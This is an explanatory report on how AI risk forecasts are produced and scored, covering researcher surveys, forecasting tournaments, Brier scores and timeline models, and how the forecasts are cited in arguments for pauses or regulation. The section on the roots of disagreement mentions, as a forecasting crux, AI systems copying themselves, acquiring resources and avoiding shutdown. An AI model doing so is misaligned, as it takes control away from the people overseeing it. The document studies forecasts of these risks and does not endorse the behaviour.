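# Trust in AI risk forecasts used to justify pauses or regulation: how they are produced, checked and revised

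## What an AI risk forecast is and how one is scored

An AI risk forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence will be able to do, or what damage it will cause, usually with a date or probability attached. Campaigners, companies and legislators cite such forecasts as reasons to slow AI down. For example, on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, moved their forecast for the "superhuman AI researcher" into 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In the same post, they urged the industry to pause or substantially slow frontier development.

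A date like that supports a pause only when combined with several other claims, and much of the confusion about AI forecasts comes from mistaking one kind of claim for another.

### What forecasters forecast

The November post gives an arrival date, which is an estimate of when someone will reach a chosen milestone. The date therefore depends on which milestone the forecasters choose. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish the moment when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its use in widely sold products and from its measurable effects on jobs or security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. Language models wrote most of the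 review's prose, and the human authors directed, checked and revised it.

A forecast of a capability level estimates what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) projected that by 2030, if progress continued at the same pace, AI systems would complete well-defined software tasks that take human engineers several days.

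Other forecasts concern the rate of progress. Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study whose organisers asked how likely it was that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%.

Other forecasts give the probability of harm. The most quoted is the extinction estimate, a stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment by a given date. A forecaster's expected arrival date does not determine their extinction estimate. For example, someone can expect superhuman AI researchers next year and still think the danger is small.

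### How they arrive at a number

The simplest method is to survey AI researchers. Organisers ask for the probability of a milestone by a given year, or for the year by which respondents think it is 50% likely, and report the median answer. Repeating the survey shows how opinion changes over time. The wording of a question also changes the answers, sometimes by more than any news does. In one survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forecasting AI also takes a different skill from building it.

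Tournaments also score participants once the answers are known. Organisers write questions with deadlines, and participants give probabilities and revise them as news comes in. Metaculus, an online platform, runs questions this way year-round, and prediction markets use money instead of scores. The method works best on short, well-specified questions. For something as vague as human-level AI, a platform has to choose a narrow, verifiable criterion, and Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the dates forecast in tournaments earlier than those in surveys. They also warn that people with a stake in AI companies have a motive to manipulate prices in thinly traded markets.

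Extrapolation assumes that a measured trend will continue. One such trend is the time horizon, measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI model completes at a given success rate. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, consider it the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding, despite its flaws. Bengio and colleagues used a horizon of about 30 minutes at 80% success, doubling every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a 40-hour working week in about 44 months, because the 80-fold increase takes a little over six doublings. Kokotajlo et al. put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, and at 4 months the same growth would take about 25 months. The two results differ only because of the estimated doubling time, and neither allows for a breakthrough or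 a plateau.

A computer model combines several such quantities and projects them forward many times, using different values for the uncertain ones. The AI Futures Project built its model around the automated coder, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) that milestone would require. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, so forecasters have to choose one themselves. In the spring of 2026, Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he used from three years to one year because a new AI model had impressed him. The group now prefers to use uplift,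 the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means no gain, so the forecasters estimate how quickly uplift minus one doubles and extend that curve until it reaches the level of an automated coder.

The last method is to write a scenario. The group's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, narrates AI progress from 2025 through 2027 in detail. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that any particular set of details is improbable and a vague story is more likely to come true, but that writing in detail makes the writers take positions. Some scenarios have no probabilities attached. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, wrote four for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and Bengio and colleagues treat all four as plausible.

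### Median and mode

Suppose a forecaster spreads her belief about a milestone over the coming years like this:

| Year | Probability of arrival in that year | Probability of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Any later year | at most 7% | above 53% |

Her modal forecast, the single most likely year, is 2027. Her median forecast, the date she thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive before or after, falls in 2030, the year the running total of her probabilities passes 50%. She can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking it 80% likely that the milestone will not arrive then. A gap like this between the mode and the median appears whenever a forecaster sees a real chance of early arrival and a long tail of later possibilities, as many people do with AI.

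AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror that mistakenly compared the group's old modal year with median results from its later work. The same comparison would make the forecaster in the table appear to have postponed the milestone by three years, even though she hadn't changed her mind. The group accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

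### Resolution, conditions and calibration

To resolve a forecast question is to settle it by what happened, using criteria fixed beforehand. "Will an AI system score above 90% on this named test by the end of next year?" is easy to resolve. When the superhuman AI researcher arrives is much harder to resolve, because that milestone is defined by what a company would prefer if given a choice it may never have to make. Outsiders might still be arguing about the date years after the event.

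Many AI forecasts are also conditional, meaning they apply only if a stated condition is met. Lifland and colleagues made their 2027 forecast on the assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies do slow down and the milestone doesn't appear, the forecast can't be scored as right or wrong. Anyone who makes such a forecast to argue for a pause will therefore be unable to test it if the argument succeeds. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts can also have the opposite effect, because predictions of rapid progress attract money and talent, which may speed up that progress.

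Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way at the US Weather Bureau. Rain fell 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%, which is consistent with good calibration, but only half the time when it was 80% or more. The forecasts helped distinguish wet days from dry ones, but the highest probabilities were far too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale.

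### The Brier score

Brier also proposed the score that now bears his name. In its common form it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all questions. Lower is better. Take an event that happens. A forecast of 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and a forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, so the second forecaster did better. Had the event not happened, the scores would have been 0.01 and 0.09, and the first forecaster would have come out ahead. (Brier's own formula adds up the errors on "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice as large.)

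Squaring the error gives a forecaster a reason to report the probability she believes. If she believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*, she should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. The second term doesn't depend on what she announces, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Shading the number up to sound an alarm, or down to sound sober, therefore worsens her score on average.

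Forecasters should be judged on their average score over many questions, because a single question proves very little. If one of ten unrelated events happens, a forecaster who said 10% every time averages 0.09, which is better than the 0.13 averaged by one who said 30% every time, even though the 30% forecast looked much better on the event that happened. A score also needs a baseline for comparison. In Brier's small worked example, rain fell on 3 of 10 occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the 0-to-2 scale. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster had shown some skill in telling wet periods from dry ones.

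### Why a 5% extinction estimate has no score

A forecaster might put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 5%. If humanity survives, the question resolves only after every law now under discussion has succeeded or failed. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecast. The only scores anyone could record are therefore those for survival, where 5% scores 0.0025, 1% scores 0.0001 and 0% scores a perfect 0. A scoring rule that normally rewards honesty would here reward whoever gave the lowest probability. Calibration cannot be checked either, because there is no set of similar cases in which to count how often a 5% forecast came true.

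The estimate can still be meaningful, but checking has to rely on other predictions by the same forecaster, who has often made near-term ones that can be compared with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's numbers for 2025 with what happened and found that progress was running at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that figure to about 75% as more data came in. They were grading their own scenario, but its predictions are published, so others can repeat the grading.

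When a forecast comes from a model, outsiders can rerun the code, replace the data and see which inputs most affect the result, but they seldom have. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic independent replication of Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 model. The model forecasts when advanced AI will arrive by comparing available computing power with estimates of the human brain's computing power. Modest changes to its biological inputs can shift the forecast by decades.

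Readers can inspect a forecast's reasoning even when there is no code. They can check whether it assumes that current methods are enough to reach human-level AI, or that AI will soon speed up AI research, and then look for evidence on that assumption. This seems to me the most neglected check, though it takes more work than comparing dates.

That leaves the forecaster's record. A forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, showed between 2011 and 2015 that people who beat the baseline by a wide margin can be identified by tracking their accuracy. Sarma and colleagues would like more tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, to build such records for AI. But they doubt how far the skill carries over, since accuracy about next year's test scores may be poor evidence of accuracy about an event without precedent. There is also no empirical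 basis yet for deciding how much weight to give a good forecaster who knows little about AI relative to an AI researcher with no forecasting record.

### From a forecast to a pause

Even an excellent forecast of when an AI capability will arrive is not enough to justify a pause or a law. Supporters of either must also argue that the capability could cause harm, that the proposed measure would reduce that harm, and that the reduction would outweigh the measure's drawbacks.

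The step to harm is itself uncertain. Bengio and colleagues stress that the relation between test performance and real-world effects is poorly understood. A model that finds software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and which side gains more depends on practical obstacles that time horizons don't measure. A delay between invention and use is less reassuring here than it is for jobs, because a system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. At this step, the November post relies on a separate claim, that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, meaning to make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. A reader could accept either this claim or the 2027 date while rejecting the other.

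Forecasters seldom ask how a measure would change the risk. A minister who knows that some disaster has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given law would reduce that chance to 19% or 5%. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend pairs of conditional forecasts, which give the probability of harm if the government adopts a measure and the probability if it does not.

Some invented figures show how much the later steps matter. Suppose a dangerous capability has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, its arrival would lead to catastrophe with a probability of 10%, and a pause would prevent one in five of those catastrophes. The pause would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one percentage point. If new evidence raises the chance of arrival to 90%, the benefit rises to 1.8 points. If the chance of arrival stays at 50% but the pause would prevent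 four in five catastrophes, the benefit is 4 points.

The last question is how to weigh the harms of acting too late against those of acting too early, and forecasters have no special standing to answer it. Acting late may mean that dangerous systems are in use before any safeguard is ready. Acting early may burden small firms more than large ones, hold back defensive uses of AI, and prevent research whose value nobody will be able to measure. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Evidence about the risks arrives more slowly than the capabilities do, so policymakers must either act before they have it or remain exposed while they wait. Two officials who accept the same forecast can still disagree about whether to act, because they differ over how much weight to give a possible catastrophe against losses that are certain.

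## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Campaigners for a pause took their best-known number from a survey of AI researchers. Katja Grace has led four such surveys for the research group AI Impacts since 2016. For each one, she and her colleagues wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences and asked when machines would reach various milestones and how bad the outcomes might be. They kept almost all the questions the same across surveys. Grace explains her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

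### Who answered and what they said

In 2022 the team invited authors from two conferences. In October 2023 it invited around 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and Grace believes the resulting survey was the largest of AI researchers up to that time. The team collected a fourth set of answers in December 2024 but took 21 months to publish them. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 2,052 of the 19,874 people on the list replied, and the team then dropped several hundred whom it had invited by mistake.

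| Survey | Replies analysed | Response rate | Median extinction estimate | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The years in the table are those by which respondents, taken together, thought the milestone 50% likely.

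The extinction estimate comes from a question near the end of the survey. In 2023, the team gave each respondent one of three versions at random. The general version was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A narrower version was about the same outcome arising from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added the time limit "within the next 100 years" to the general version.

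The 2023 medians were 5% for the general version, 5% for the version with a deadline and 10% for the one about losing control. The 10% is inconsistent with the 5% for the general version, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording evidently affected the answers. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the outcome easier to imagine.

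Researchers also disagree much more than the medians suggest. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, examined the 1,321 answers that researchers gave to the general version in 2023. The mean was 16.2%, about three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. The middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%, so saying that "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" implies more agreement than there was.

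In the December 2024 survey, the median for the general version was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The median had doubled, but the mean had risen by only about two points. People favour round numbers, so the median tends to be either 5% or 10%, and a fairly small rise in the share answering 10% or more can move it from one to the other. Grace and her co-authors found that between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on the version. Portfolio reports that in the later survey the share across all versions was 51%, and that 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

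### How wording moves the dates

The dates in these surveys depend on question wording even more than the probabilities do. Grace's team asks each timing question in two ways. Under the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents name the years by which a milestone has, for example, a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. Under the fixed-years framing, they are given the years and supply the probabilities. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, so a person with settled beliefs would give matching answers, but the fixed-years framing tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues found that such framings shift the dates by 10 to 15 years within a single definition. Grace's team had already divided its respondents between the two framings in 2016, as *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) records, and has combined both sets of answers in its headline dates since then.

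Even the headline dates require some judgement. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) describes the two steps that produce them. Each respondent supplies only three pairs of a year and a probability, so the analyst has to fit a continuous curve to each person's answers, then merge the curves of hundreds of people who disagree. There are several defensible ways to do each step.

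Asking about occupations instead of tasks changes the forecasts most. In the latest survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people before 2042. For every occupation, the corresponding year was 2098, 56 years later. But an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

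Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to full automation requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the questionnaire tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. The gap may arise partly because respondents estimate dates for particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, before they reach the question about all occupations, and then have to picture the last job to be automated. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large.

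Advocates of urgent regulation can quote 2042, the date for all tasks, while opponents can quote 2098, the date for all occupations, and both will be citing the same researchers accurately. The direction of change is more reliable than either date. Between 2022 and the end of 2024, the date for all tasks moved 17 years earlier and the date for all occupations 66 years earlier.

### The 2022 survey and the pause letter of 2023

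On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter gave no date for human-level AI and no probability of catastrophe. It argued from the present situation, claiming that current systems were becoming competitive with people at general tasks, that companies were racing to build more powerful ones, and that nobody could reliably understand or control the results. It cited academic work on the risks and quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review might become important before companies trained future systems.

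Two days after the letter was published, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin cited the survey in the New York Times. They wrote that more than 700 researchers had answered it in 2022, and that half had given a 10% or greater chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. They compared this to boarding an aeroplane after half of the engineers who built it had warned of a 10% chance of a crash. Harris and Raskin had used the same statistic in a widely watched talk earlier that month, but mentioned only extinction.

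Their claim was wrong in a way that is easy to miss. The 10% median belonged to the version about losing control, which only about 160 people had answered. The median for the general version was 5%. The small number isn't in itself a serious problem, because Grace's team had picked those people at random from the respondents, and a random sample of 160 estimates a share of one half to within about eight percentage points. The trouble is that the writers took the version with the higher answer and presented it as the view of the whole group. (By December 2024 the claim had become true, since a little over half of respondents across all versions then gave at least 10%.)

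The comparison with aeroplanes is also misleading. Aircraft engineers can draw on a long record of flights and failures, and passengers want to know the risk of one particular flight. Respondents to Grace's survey had no such record, and most were given no time frame for their forecasts.

Journalists have often shortened the result in the same way. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* covered the 2023 survey but left disempowerment out of the headline. Grace concedes in the AI Impacts FAQ that this matters. Nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and some respondents wrote that they were thinking of other things.

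### Objections to the surveys and the replies

The most common complaint is about the people who didn't answer. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post summarising the 2023 results, a reader argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk were probably less likely to open the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. No calculation can rule this out, because the response rate was 15%, and if the other 85% would all have said 0%, the true median would be 0%.

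Grace's reply rests on indirect evidence. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few quit when extinction came up. Only 10.3% said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, which roughly limits how many could have come from the AI safety community. The most persuasive evidence is that respondents who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" gave the same median as the full sample, 5%, so the overall figure can't be the result of enthusiasts for the topic taking part.

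I find this a good answer to the charge of bias, but it has a cost. It means that people who can barely remember thinking about AI's effects on society give the same number as everybody else. That makes it harder to believe that the number contains much expertise. (Respondents who had thought about the matter a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers.)

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that the question invites speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist, and that this draws attention away from more urgent problems. Grace answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a concern, and that at least one survey should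 measure this. They are partly addressing different issues, because answers to a vague question can show that researchers don't dismiss the possibility without showing how likely it is.

People who say 5% may also mean something far smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, once gave respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace points out in the AI Impacts FAQ that a respondent who meant 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. She also notes that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. Still, answers that can shift this much with the question's format don't reflect firmly held beliefs, at least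 in that group of respondents.

Grace regards the numbers as rough estimates that need closer study, and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. They do refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried, which she considers their main value. Other critics argue that governments shouldn't use such probabilities at all.

The survey results don't show that researchers want a pause. Respondents to the December 2024 survey were asked what global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Portfolio reports that 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. A campaigner may cite the 10% figure to argue for slowing down, but the respondents were evenly divided on whether to do so. Support for a "much slower" pace had grown since the previous survey, but only from 5% to 9%. Most respondents (72%) wanted more research on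 AI safety.

### Other groups, other numbers

Estimates vary with who is asked and what they are asked. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) covers another team's 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome on the scale of human extinction at 2% if machines reached human level. People who work on long-term AI risk gave much higher answers in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. This is to be expected, since people who think AI is likely to be catastrophic have more reason to work on preventing it. A reader of those results noted that three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced notably lower figures on similar questions.

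By the autumn of 2026, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet had asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction from AI, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg gave 60% to 80%, while others thought the risk was low and some declined to give a number because too little is known. The campaign group Palisade Research published interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about half, and another, Neel Nanda, put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't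 representative.

Some AI risk figures cover harms far less severe than extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a report in which more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance of "catastrophic harm" from AI within five years unless developers introduced more safeguards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which published the report, counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic, so a sufficiently expensive cyberattack would qualify even if nobody died. The 10% in that report is therefore not comparable to the 10% in Grace's latest survey.

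Kauk put the general version of Grace's question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers' 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. As Kauk says, these answers probably echo published estimates and other human writing, so an official who checks the survey's 10% against a chatbot's answer may just be getting the same estimate back, without seeing how much the researchers disagreed.

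### A tournament about extinction

Surveys record only people's first answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to test whether people would give better answers, and agree more, if they had months to argue and some money at stake. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The experts specialised in AI, biosecurity, nuclear war, climate change or existential risk in general. Participants forecast dozens of questions, some due to resolve within a couple of years and others as late as 2100.

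The tournament ran from June to October and had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they could discuss the questions and revise their forecasts. The organisers next merged these into mixed teams, so that people who disagreed had to deal with each other's arguments. Finally, each team read another team's summary of its reasoning and could revise one last time.

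The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the near-term questions and for explanations that others found persuasive. In 2022 they could not reward accuracy about 2100, so for the long-range questions they used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the median answers of the superforecasters and the experts and are scored once those medians are known. The hope is that predicting the considered judgement of careful people requires careful thought about the question. But the method could also reward simply knowing what one's colleagues believe, and nobody can tell the difference until the question resolves.

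The questions were more tightly defined than those in the surveys. "Extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained alive, and "catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. Disempowerment alone didn't count as either.

| Outcome caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters, median | AI experts, median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

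The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Karger and colleagues found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and even though there were prizes for persuading others.

Both groups had an obvious weakness. The superforecasters had earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within a year or so, where forecasters usually do better by expecting less change than the headlines suggest. The experts included many people with links to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, and some had chosen their field because they thought the risk was high. The tournament couldn't settle which weakness mattered more, but it produced near-term forecasts that researchers could later check against events.

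### The 2025 scoring

In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had resolved. It could not tell whether the superforecasters or the experts were more accurate overall. But the questions ranged from climate technology to nuclear weapons, so the result is weak evidence about who understands AI.

Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The institute looked at four tests of AI capability: competition mathematics for school students, exam questions across many subjects, reading comprehension and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the results that AI systems achieved, and the experts 24.6%. The largest error was on the Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by then at 2.3%, and the experts at 8.6%. Those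 forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where lower is better.

The experts did better on AI, but their forecasts were still poor, and the results come from a handful of questions that tend to move together, so it would be rash to rank the groups on them. If language models improve faster than expected, they will beat forecasts on most tests at once, and four misses are then closer to one large mistake.

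The institute also checked whether participants who had been more accurate in the near term gave higher or lower probabilities of catastrophe, and found no meaningful relationship. On this evidence, a forecaster's record doesn't help in choosing between the 0.38% and 3% estimates, and people who anticipated AI progress were not systematically more worried about its consequences.

### Why the two camps disagree

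The participants may have failed to converge because they hadn't engaged enough. Rosenberg and colleagues, also at the institute, tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it, and had them spend weeks reading, talking to one another and searching for the source of their disagreement. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%.

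The researchers then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a participant's mind. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030, so that the two camps could at least agree on what to watch. The best one they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the camps.

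The forecasts changed when participants considered the next thousand years and a broader set of very bad outcomes, including a world in which most people's lives go badly. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. So the sceptics also thought advanced AI could do serious harm, but many expected it to take far longer to become powerful, or expected people to notice problems and respond in time, at least during this century. The concerned group thought rapid, decisive change was much more plausible.

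Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the camps differ mainly in these general expectations about how the world changes, which no single piece of near-term evidence is likely to overturn. Officials therefore can't count on more debate among experts to settle the disagreement, since several weeks of it barely changed the median forecasts.

### Keeping score since 2025

The institute's next project, usually called LEAP, was meant to produce a longer record. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of the questions resolve within a few years.

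In the first results, experts disagreed with each other about as much as with anyone else. They estimated the probability that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. The most optimistic quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and the least optimistic quarter gave 30% or less (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The median expert also expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies, who were predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. The public generally expected less progress than the experts did.

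Even this project had a problem with wording. The institute announced in *Introducing LEAP* that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI would do years of research in days or weeks, and a 28% chance of slow progress. A reader objected that the report's data didn't support this summary. The panellists had estimated what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of events, and the institute had presented these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist could be certain that 23% of her colleagues will call progress rapid and still think there is no chance that it will be.

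By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had come to expect faster AI progress than experts did on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when each group expected an AI model to complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median estimate was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. All three groups expected AI to handle tasks of between three and four hours at that success rate by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a stronger model to its chart. According to Benjamin Todd, a panel member, AI had already reached three hours in April.

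Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared various groups' forecasts over the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In his view, a reader who took their claims about the next six months to mean the next six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

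Some forecasts were far too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, which was close to what he had expected for 2030. He also predicted a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year before that. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

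The researchers in Grace's December 2024 survey did no better on mathematics. Their median date for AI solving a major unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, and doing so may take years, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. He had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

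Todd is scoring his own forecasts here as well as other people's. He argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so the finding that almost everyone expected progress to be too slow also favors his position. He chose which comparisons to include, and some of his early predictions were too vague to score. To his credit, he lists his own misses prominently and explains two of them. In early 2025 he had predicted a pace between the fast trend that began in 2024 and the slower one before it. He had also overlooked that, on a steady exponential trend, if a test score rises from 2% to 4% in one period, it will later rise from 10% to 20% in a period of the same length, not from 10% to 12%.

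Todd published in October 2026, but many of the forecasts were for the end of the year. He can already count a forecast as too low if AI has beaten it, but he can't yet count one as too high, because AI still has two months to reach it. Scoring forecasts early therefore overstates how many were too low. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high. The mathematics results are too far beyond the forecasts for this bias to explain them, but it is a reason not to put much weight on the exact ranking.

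The forecasts underestimated what AI can do, but they were more accurate about how quickly the economy would respond. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

### From speed to catastrophe

Superforecasters badly underestimated the pace of AI, but this doesn't show that their extinction estimate is far too low. The probability that AI causes extinction by 2100 is the probability that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the probability that it then causes extinction before the deadline. Evidence about the pace of AI mainly affects the first factor.

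In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median probability that human-level AI would arrive by 2100 was about 75%. Together with their extinction estimate of 0.38%, that implies a roughly 0.5% chance of extinction if such AI arrives. (Medians from different questions don't strictly multiply, so these figures are only an illustration.) If recent progress convinced them that arrival this century was certain, their extinction estimate would rise from 0.38% to 0.51%. The same change would bring them to the experts' 3% only if they had started with a probability of arrival below 13%, so most of the gap between the two groups must lie in how dangerous they think powerful AI would be.

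Speed can still affect the danger. If AI arrives in 2028 instead of 2060, governments and companies have three fewer decades to develop safeguards, and there are three more decades before 2100 in which something could go wrong. The thousand-year answers suggest that some sceptics gave a low figure for this century partly because they expected slow change. Faster progress should raise their estimates, though by how much depends on why they thought a disaster would take so long.

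A forecast's deadline also affects how much it depends on the speed of AI progress. The probability of a catastrophe by 2030 depends almost entirely on how likely dangerous AI is to exist by then. A forecaster who raises that likelihood from 10% to 50% should multiply her estimate of catastrophe by five if nothing else has changed. Evidence about the speed of progress is therefore more useful to a pause campaign concerned with the next few years than to one concerned with the whole century.

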